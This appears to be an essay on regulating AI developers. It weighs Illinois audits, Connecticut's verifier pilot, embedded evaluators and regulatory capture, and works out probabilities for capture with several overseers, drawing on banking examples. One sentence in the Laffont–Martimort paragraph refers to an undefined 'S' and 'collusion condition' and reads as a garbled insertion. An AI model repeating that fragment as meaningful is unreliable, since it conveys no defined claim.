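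Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the audits cover developers' safety practices. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures than to judging whether a particular model is safe, because a developer may release several models between audits. The first companies audited will also influence what auditors come to regard as normal practice. Illinois could limit that influence by publishing guidance on what an audit should contain.

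Connecticut has chosen a smaller experiment, a pilot programme in which state-approved organisations will assess AI systems. Freedman reports that Virginia has also passed a bill on independent verification. A pilot lets a state compare ways of paying and assigning verifiers before making verification compulsory. Connecticut could learn a lot by having two verifiers assess the same system and comparing their reports.

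In their September agreement with Trump, the leading companies also promised to work with independent auditors. A developer could go further and let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as government examiners do at large banks. That would address one of the main weaknesses of outside testing, which is that the developer decides what the tester sees.

But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their findings. If a developer could end the arrangement at will, an evaluator that wanted to stay would have some reason to soften its criticism. Evaluators who shared an office with a developer's engineers for months might also come to see problems as the engineers do, the kind of cultural capture that James Kwak described in finance. Rotating evaluators would help, as would limiting how soon they could take a job at the company.

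A statute could require the largest developers to give assigned evaluators this access. It could also set a maximum delay before publication and let only the agency approve redactions. Developers could still protect their trade secrets, but they could not hide a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

### Whether several overseers are harder to capture

A state's auditor, a private verifier and a federal agency could all examine the same developer. Whether this makes capture harder depends on what each is allowed to do. Suppose each of the three overseers has an independent 30 percent chance of favouring the industry.

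| What the overseers can do | What a developer needs in order to succeed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each can publish a warning | All three favour the industry | 3% |
| The developer needs approval from any one | At least one favours the industry | 66% |

Adding overseers greatly reduces the risk of capture when each can raise the alarm, but increases it when a developer can choose the most lenient one. Requiring every overseer to approve each model also carries a risk, because an incumbent could block a rival by winning over just one of them.

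The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that if regulators divide the information about a company, each can hide only part of it and has less to offer in return for a bribe or a job. In the collusion condition, this lowers the S that each regulator controls. The protection weakens if the regulators coordinate their favours.

Banking provides evidence that a second overseer can expose a lenient one. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule that the banks do not choose. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This does not prove that banks had captured the state supervisors, who may have worried more about local jobs or had fewer resources. But without the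 rotation, it would have been hard to tell whether the gap came from differences between the banks or between the supervisors.

AI overseers could alternate in the same way, with a state's auditor examining a developer one year and a federally assigned verifier the next. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by stopping states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. Congress could keep a single set of national safety standards and still let states check whether developers met them.

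As with commissioners, having several overseers loses much of its benefit if the same belief or source of money influences them all. Overseers with different funders, staff and testing methods would protect the public better than three organisations repeating the same test.

Each extra overseer also adds fixed costs, which fall hardest on smaller developers. They could save money by submitting one set of records to all the overseers, who would each run their own checks on different parts of it. One agency should make the final decision on a model, so that a developer knows whose approval it needs and the public knows whom to blame. The other overseers should be free to publish their disagreement.
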